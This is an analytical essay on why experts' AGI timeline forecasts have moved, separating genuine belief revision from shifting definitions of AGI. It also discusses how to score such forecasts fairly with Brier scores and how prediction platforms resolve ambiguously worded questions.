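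This was a real but modest change of belief towards more powerful AI. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Opinion on the panel was much less uniform than the chart suggests. The question is about impact by 2040, not a date, so the answers can't show how many years anyone's AGI forecast moved. The comparison also covers only two points in time, so if forecasts moved later in late 2025 and then moved further in the other direction in early 2026, the result would appear as one small change.

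The same panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median would be roughly 2057, so a reader who overlooked it would place the forecast about seven years too early. Even this definition isn't entirely stable, because a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance", not the 90th percentile. If the institute repeats the question with the same definition, it can measure how much the experts' dates change.

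Other fixed questions cover too short a period to help. The AI Digest's 2025 survey, discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, also asked everyone the same questions, but only about progress within a single year.

### Shared movement and new events

The best argument that people have mostly changed their beliefs is that so many of them moved their dates in the same direction at about the same time. If each person had adopted a new definition for their own reasons, some dates should have moved earlier and others later. A change of definition also can't explain why forecasts on fixed questions moved in the same directions as the individual forecasts, at least until early 2026.

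But if AI passes some people's threshold for AGI without transforming the world, many people may raise their thresholds at once, and their forecasts will move later together. Agüera y Arcas thinks the standard has risen in this way. People who all use the term "AGI" can also seem to agree more than they do. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. But Altman had talked about matching very skilled workers, Hassabis about inventing something like relativity, and Amodei about a "country of geniuses".

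Forecasts that move together are also weaker evidence about AI if forecasters copy one another. Lifland attributes one of his changes partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In a Metaculus comment that Alexander quotes, Kokotajlo made the related point that big events lead people to revisit and discuss their forecasts, so changes that come from thinking through old arguments tend to cluster around the same dates. Such changes are still belief revision, but ten people who make them together don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about AI.

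The argument for definitional drift is that many of the largest changes in individual forecasts coincided with a change in the event being forecast. Kokotajlo's date moved about 20 years earlier in 2020, when he switched to forecasting a "point of no return". Lifland's moved 19 years later when he switched from "weakly general AI" to transformative AI. Cotra's moved ten years earlier when she lowered her threshold, and Altman went from placing AGI in the future to placing it in the past within eleven months. With definitions held fixed, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts changed by only about one and a half to three and a half years between April 2025 and April 2026.

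This comparison exaggerates the role of definitions, because a distant date has more room to move. In 2022 Cotra cut her expected wait from about 30 years to 18, or by 40%. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his wait for the AC from nearly four years to a little over two, also by about 40%, without changing the event he was forecasting. His 20-year jump in 2020 also looks less suspicious because the forecast on the easier Metaculus question fell by 22 years after GPT-3, with the question's wording unchanged. The Metaculus forecasters later reversed most of their change and he didn't, but their revision shows that a change of that size was possible without a new definition.

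A change of belief can also lead someone to adopt a new definition, as when Cotra lowered her threshold. In such cases, the timing of the changes doesn't show whether the new belief or the new definition changed the forecast date.

### An estimate for each person

Changes in definition and belief can move a date in opposite directions, so the net change may leave out most of the movement. A better measure is the definition's share of the total years moved, ignoring direction. Between 2022 and 2026, Cotra's change in belief moved her date about ten years earlier and her harder definition moved it about six years later, so the definition accounts for six of the 16 years, or just under 40%. For Lifland's coding forecast between April 2025 and January 2026, the share is about a fifth if he expected a superhuman coder six months after the AC. The share is zero for his and Kokotajlo's AC and TED-AI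 forecasts between January and April 2026. Cotra's 2022 update can't be divided this way because she gave no new date for her old definition.

Among forecasters who specify what they are predicting, a reasonable guess is that changed definitions account for about a fifth of the revision in their timelines, with a range from none to about two fifths. This estimate is based on three people who are all unusually careful about definitions, so the share is probably higher among people who use "AGI" loosely. Changed definitions probably account for most of Altman's revision. An average across all forecasters would depend mainly on how many of each kind it included.

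The table's last column shows the gap between the dates a person gave for two events on the same occasion. Switching the definition of AGI from one event to the other would have moved the person's forecast by roughly that much.

| Person | Main source of movement | Reason | Same-day gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Mainly drift | AGI moved from the future to the past in eleven months, while he still placed more demanding abilities in the future | None available |
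| Brockman | Undecidable | AI had become better at using computers, but he didn't say which definition GPT-6 Astra met | None available |
| Legg | Mainly revision, but small | He gave the same date for the same event in 2023 and 2025, about a year later than his 2011 forecast implied | 3–6, from minimal to full AGI |
| Hassabis, early 2025 to January 2026 | Undecidable | His date moved later as he added physical intelligence, and he gave no separate date without it | None available |
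| Hassabis, June to October 2026 | Mainly revision | He said he was updating towards an earlier date and announced no new definition | None available |
| Cotra | Mixed | She used an easier event in 2022 and a harder one in 2026, and also came to expect much faster progress | About 3, between the first and last stages of automating AI research |
| Christiano | Undecidable | He gave the same probabilities for two different events and no later forecast for either | None available |
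| Amodei | Mainly revision, but small | His definition has stayed the same since 2024 and his earliest date moved by a year at most, though he gave no median | None available |
| Kokotajlo | Mainly revision | He has repeatedly dated the same events since 2025, though his 2020 forecast was for a different one | About 1, from AC to TED-AI |
| Lifland | Mainly revision since 2025 | He has kept the same definition of AGI since then, but his earlier forecasts switched between events | About 3, from AC to TED-AI |

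## How to score forecasts whose definition changed

Judging whether someone is good at forecasting AGI requires comparing their forecast with what happened, not just knowing why their date moved. The result can depend more on the definition of "AGI" than on how fast AI advanced.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it arrives by then and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

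That difference of 0.60 is very large. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its pooled community forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021, and 0.107 for a more elaborate method that weighted each user. If someone had answered 100 questions, a ruling on what "AGI" meant in one of them could change their average score by 0.006, six times the difference between those two methods.

The Brier score gives people a reason to report what they believe, which some simpler rules don't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, where higher is better. Under that rule, a person who believes the chance is 80% and reports p can expect a score of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, so they do best by reporting 100%. Their expected Brier score is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 0.8. A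 scoring rule that rewards honest reporting in this way is called "proper".

A Brier score is unreliable when the forecast event is vague. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance of "AGI" by a deadline, and by then AI has met a lenient reading of the term but not a strict one. If there is a 30% chance that the forecaster meant the lenient reading, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. This is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%, but it mostly reflects our ignorance of what the forecaster meant.

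Vagueness also changes the probability a forecaster should give, because the forecast must account for how the judge will read the question. Someone who puts 90% on the lenient event and 20% on the strict one, and sees a 30% chance that the judge will choose the lenient reading, should answer 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. Expectations about judgment affected a bet on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* planned to resolve it Yes only if most industry experts agreed that AI had qualified. The creator basically expected AI to qualify but bet on No, doubting that the experts would recognize it.

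A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. So if someone gives only a median of 2028, their score at the end of 2028 is the same whether or not AGI has arrived. A long series of medians would be informative, because about half of the events should happen by their median dates, but hardly anyone has published more than a few for AGI. We have much more to score when a forecaster also gives probabilities for earlier and later years.

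### Four rules for a changed definition

Imagine three people who each gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by a certain deadline. When the deadline comes, AI has met an easy definition of AGI but not a hard one. Since making their forecasts, Ana has switched from the hard definition to the easy one, and Ben from the easy one to the hard one. Neither wrote a definition down at the time, but suppose we could find out what they meant. Chloe wrote down the hard definition and has kept it.

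| Rule | Ana lowers the bar | Ben raises the bar | Chloe states it precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the definition in force when the forecast was made | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Use the forecaster's current definition | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Score every reasonable reading | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Exclude what nobody can resolve from the public wording | No score | No score | 0.64 |

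Scoring forecasts by the current definition lets people improve their scores after the fact by changing their definitions. Ana gains by loosening hers because she predicted that AGI would come. A skeptic who gave the easy event only a 20% chance would gain just as much by tightening the definition. Ben loses by tightening his, although his original forecast was good.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* used a version of this rule. It adopted the definition in OpenAI's charter unless the company's board changed it. That makes sense for a question about what OpenAI will claim, but it would be a bad way to score a forecast about AI, because the board could make a system count as AGI sooner by editing the charter. A company can also delete a definition. In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk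 rating for persuasion from medium to high. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework that April, so nobody's forecast could be scored.

Scoring a forecast under every reasonable reading shows the uncertainty more honestly. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) does something similar when it grades its own annual forecasts. Of 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. It reports a hit rate of 53% if partial hits count for nothing and 59% if they count for half. For the ten forecasts from 2025, with two hits and five partial hits, the same two methods give 20% and 45%. The wider gap shows that the 2025 result depends much more on how the grader counts partial hits.

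Ana can quote the better end of her range, while Chloe has only a single score of 0.64. A simple remedy is to publish the whole range but use the worse end when comparing forecasters. Vague forecasters would then do best by answering 50%, which scores 0.25 either way, or by defining their terms.

Excluding unclear forecasts is worse for Chloe, because she is the only one of the three with a bad score. Exclusion can also distort forecasts. Metaculus warns against questions that have a clear way to resolve Yes but no clear way to resolve No. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AGI will be unmistakable by the deadline and a 60% chance that the judges will disagree and drop the question. A forecaster should answer 100%, because the forecast will count only if the answer is Yes.

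The best default is to score a forecast by the definition in force when it was made. This gives Ben credit for a good forecast and denies Ana credit for an event she didn't predict. If nobody can recover that definition, the next best choice is to report a range of scores. Scorers should exclude a forecast only when no reasonable reading of it has a clear answer.

Revised measurements can change a forecast's grade even when the definition stays fixed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* rated AI's effect on the speed of software research as behind the scenario's pace, mainly because the group had revised its estimate of that effect in early 2025. The correction was legitimate and the group disclosed it, but a reader who saw only the grade might think that AI had slowed down.

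### Why a redefinition is a new forecast

If someone redefines AGI, they should make a new forecast with its own date and probability. The old forecast should stay on the record and be scored at its deadline. Ana's 80% doesn't apply to the easy event, because she never gave a probability for it. If she had thought about it at the time, she might have said 95%. The supposed score of 0.04 therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of any forecast she made.

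The main objection to scoring forecasts by their original definition is that people can improve their definitions as they learn. In 2018, a sensible person might have defined AGI by its ability to pass as human in conversation, expecting that this would require most other human abilities. They might since have seen that AI can pass as human without most of those abilities, and switched to a definition based on useful work. Scoring them by the old definition seems to penalize them for understanding AI better, while someone who never noticed the problem keeps a consistent record.

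Metaculus' question about "weakly general AI" shows that a definition can become a poor measure of the abilities it was meant to track. Under the criteria in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the system must do well on the mathematics section of the SAT after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. It must also learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. A Manifold trader doubted that any company would remove SAT questions from its training data just to satisfy Metaculus. AI could therefore have the intended abilities for years before anyone built a system that qualified. In July 2026 the question was still open, and Metaculus' median forecast was September 2027.

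This is a good reason to stop using the old definition for new forecasts, but not to change the old score. The score measures how well someone predicted a particular event, even if the event turned out to be uninteresting. A forecaster who has learned something can explain why the old event was a poor guide, and the new forecast will be tested separately. If they could replace the event afterwards, they would choose it knowing what AI had become able to do. But a reader deciding whom to trust about the next ten years may reasonably care more about a well-argued new definition than about one old forecast that was wrong.

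Sometimes the old event can't be judged. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on a conversation contest that last took place in 2019, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. A forecaster who asks for the same treatment should have to show that no one can determine the outcome, since almost anyone with a bad forecast could say they no longer care about the event.

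### Altman's forecast and the problem of judging yourself

Altman will decide for himself whether OpenAI has met his forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026. He gave no probability. Assuming he meant 80%, his Brier score will be 0.04 if he says yes and 0.64 if he says no.

We would learn very little about AI from a yes from Altman, because outsiders may be unable to check it and the charter's definition has more than one reasonable reading. The fair result would then be the full range from 0.04 to 0.64. A no would be more informative, because he would be ruling against himself.

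Some prediction markets avoid defining AGI by resolving based on what companies announce. A Polymarket market resolves Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI, according to the data site Struct. People could still argue over whether Brockman's statement in September that he personally thought "we're there" counts. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved No, although Altman suggested in December 2025 that AGI had gone "whooshing by".

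These markets also forecast an announcement of AGI rather than its arrival. The Information found that Polymarket and Kalshi gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year. Manifold's traders, meanwhile, thought AGI was equally likely to arise before or after 2036. A company could announce AGI long before most people think it exists, or build it without announcing it.

### Anthropic's forecast and the critic's probability

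Greenblatt's three tests make Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI much easier to judge. But he also had to supply the probability, about 50% by early 2027, which means Anthropic will score about 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives by then.

Other readings of Anthropic's wording give very different scores. Reading "could" as 25% gives the company a score of 0.06 if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then and 0.56 if it does. Reading "we expect" as 70% gives it 0.49 if powerful AI doesn't arrive and 0.09 if it does. So if powerful AI is late, a forecast based on "could" will score much better than one based on "we expect".

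Comparing two forecasts of the same event tells us more. Greenblatt gave his version of powerful AI about a 6% chance. If it doesn't arrive in time, he scores 0.004 to Anthropic's 0.25. If it does, he scores 0.88. He is judging his own forecast against Anthropic's, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but his rule favors Anthropic. If AI passes some of his tests and fails others, both forecasters should get a range of scores. Anthropic never agreed to his tests, so its score will be for his restatement of its forecast. The company could fix this by accepting or amending the tests before the outcome is known.

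A careless restatement can cause a forecast to be scored against the wrong standard. After Amodei's 2023 interview, a Manifold user created a market on his forecast of an AI like a generally educated human, and planned to settle it with a poll asking whether "AGI as smart as a 'generally educated human'" existed at the end of 2025. Amodei had forecast only a model that could seem educated for an hour. The user had added the word "AGI", so voters could reject the forecast because AI had not met some other standard.

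### Samotsvety's written test

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined the arrival of AGI much more specifically, as the moment when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test. Human judges try in good faith to identify the AI, while human participants try to show that they are human. Those participants do better than 95% of the population on general and specific knowledge questions, and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants.

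Eight forecasters gave this event chances ranging from 20% to 40% by 2030. Their average was 31%, slightly higher than the 28% listed for the group in the Effective Altruism Forum's table. The average forecast scores 0.48 if a system able to pass exists by 2030, and it scores 0.10 if none does.

Samotsvety told its forecasters to interpret the test "in spirit" to avoid annoying edge cases, which brings back some of the ambiguity that the written test was supposed to remove. The group recognized that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. An AI might give itself away by knowing too much, or because its developers had trained it not to pretend to be human. Such an AI wouldn't meet the definition as written, but it could well meet it in spirit. Samotsvety also didn't name a judge or set a date for a test.

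Existing experiments don't settle whether an AI can pass a serious Turing test. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* discussed a study in which participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. The traders thought a serious test would need expert judges and hours of questioning, and they doubted that anyone was planning one. The May 2029 estimate on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) partly depends on whether somebody organizes such a test.

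Samotsvety's forecast is still the easiest of the three to score, because a judge can score it against both the written test and the stated spirit, and publish both results. The group also printed its previous forecast, a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, next to the new one, which gave a 50% chance by about 2041. But it called the earlier question only "similar", so part of the change could come from the definition.

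Such a test would still be necessary for forecasters with a good past record. Samotsvety pointed out that its own record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year.

### Skeptics who raise the bar

The same rules apply to people who expected less from AI. In July 2024 forecasters began answering Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), which asked about François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Their median was July 2026, and they gave about a 25% chance of success before late June 2025. The question resolved on December 20, 2024. Only four people took part, so this example is an illustration and can't show what skeptics in general expected.

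ARC's creators then released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved No. Someone who had given the original ARC threshold a 20% chance by the end of 2024 still scores 0.64. The ARC-AGI-2 result doesn't improve that score, though a separate forecast about it could score well. The later question also covered only the winning entry in a contest, not every commercial model.

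Researchers need a harder test when AI has nearly mastered the old one, and it's fair to make one. The old result still stands. The new test becomes a problem only when someone uses it to claim that their forecast about the old one was right.

*2025 in AI predictions* records Jessica Taylor's 2023 forecast about a puzzle that asked for 20 words with particular patterns of repetition. She said she wouldn't be surprised if AI solved that exact puzzle by 2025, but thought "something nearby" that was easy for people would probably remain unsolved. She could have kept searching for a nearby puzzle that AI failed to defend the forecast. Instead, she graded it false and wrote that she had underestimated progress in language models.

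### How forecasting platforms handle ambiguous wording

Metaculus compares the criteria for resolving a question to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the written text when they can, because two people who read it carefully should be forecasting the same event. If the facts are unclear, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, they annul it. Neither result affects anyone's score. The administrators may clarify an open question, but prefer to do so early, before a changed meaning can hurt people who have already answered. For especially important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council of one or more people with authority to decide. The older "weakly general AI" question can similarly be decided by a majority vote of its author and two AI experts whom the author chooses.

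Manifold's disputed question *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had no such arrangement. It described AGI as AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, including learning quickly and from experience. About two dozen questions, including this one, used the same criteria with different years. After the creator deleted their account, nobody was left to say what the criteria meant.

A moderator proposed using the adversarial Turing test from *AGI When?*, whose own criteria were still a draft. Some traders objected that the test had nothing to do with AGI, and one said they had bet on the question precisely because it didn't use a Turing test. Others insisted on keeping the requirement to learn from experience, which the new test would have dropped. The moderator also suggested requiring an AI that could do everything a human remote worker does, but a trader replied that such a system might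 do its job without learning quickly. Some people wanted to cancel the whole set of questions, while others argued that taking back profits years later would discourage long-term forecasts. The moderator openly had a large bet on No, and one trader asked for moderators with no money at stake.

On November 2, 2025, a moderator added a rule to the sister question for 2027. The question would resolve No if another Manifold market had resolved No for 2027 and every earlier year. If the other market resolved Yes, the moderators would "dig into the nitty gritty". The rule gave a clear condition for No but left Yes largely undefined. People who had already bet had been forecasting the event as the question's creator defined it, so a fair scoring system would score their forecasts by the creator's wording and apply the new rule only to later ones.

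Platforms that handle real money have the same difficulty. Kalshi's staff decide whether an event meets the criteria. Polymarket relies on votes by people who own a particular cryptocurrency, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of theirs to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a case in which traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organizations wouldn't call a suit, and the voters decided that it didn't count. He kept wearing borderline outfits over the following months, and journalists started calling them suits. The voters changed sides several times before settling on No. The usual meaning of "suit" had shifted while the question was open, much as the meaning of "AGI" has.

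The two companies can also settle the same event differently. Fortune (2026) reports that the rapper Cardi B danced in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, but it was unclear whether she sang. Polymarket decided that she had performed, which traders disputed. Kalshi settled at the last price before it paused trading, paying 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share.

A partial result like this can work for Brier scores too. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving an ambiguous event to a probability, such as 75% Yes, instead of canceling the question. Suppose a judge resolves AGI to 30% because there is a 30% chance that the lenient reading was meant. The 80% forecast then scores (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25, compared with the earlier expected score of 0.46. For any forecast p,

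0.3(p − 1)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

The two methods' scores always differ by 0.21, so both methods rank forecasters in the same order on that question. But the judge still has to choose the 30%. Using the market's last price, as Kalshi did, would be circular for AGI because it would score forecasters against their own collective guess.

### A record for the next forecast

A forecaster could prevent many of these disputes by filling in a short form before giving a date. The form should include any conditions on the forecast, because they can change the probability considerably. Samotsvety's forecasters, for example, thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if there was no crisis over Taiwan. The form should also include median dates for one event easier than AGI and one harder. If the forecaster later uses "AGI" to mean one of those events, readers can see how far apart the original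 dates for that event and AGI were. The forecaster should then fill in a new form and keep the old one.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Event | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unreleased systems count. |
| Date | Forecast made on December 5, 2026, for the period up to December 31, 2028 |
| Probability | 70% |
| Condition | No government halts AI development for more than six months. If one does, the forecast receives no score. |
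| Judge | Three named researchers with no stake in an AI company, by majority vote. If they can't agree on the meaning, they publish a score for each reading. |
| Easier threshold | AI completes half of the company's day-long coding tasks without help: median mid-2027 |
| Harder threshold | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: median end of 2030 |
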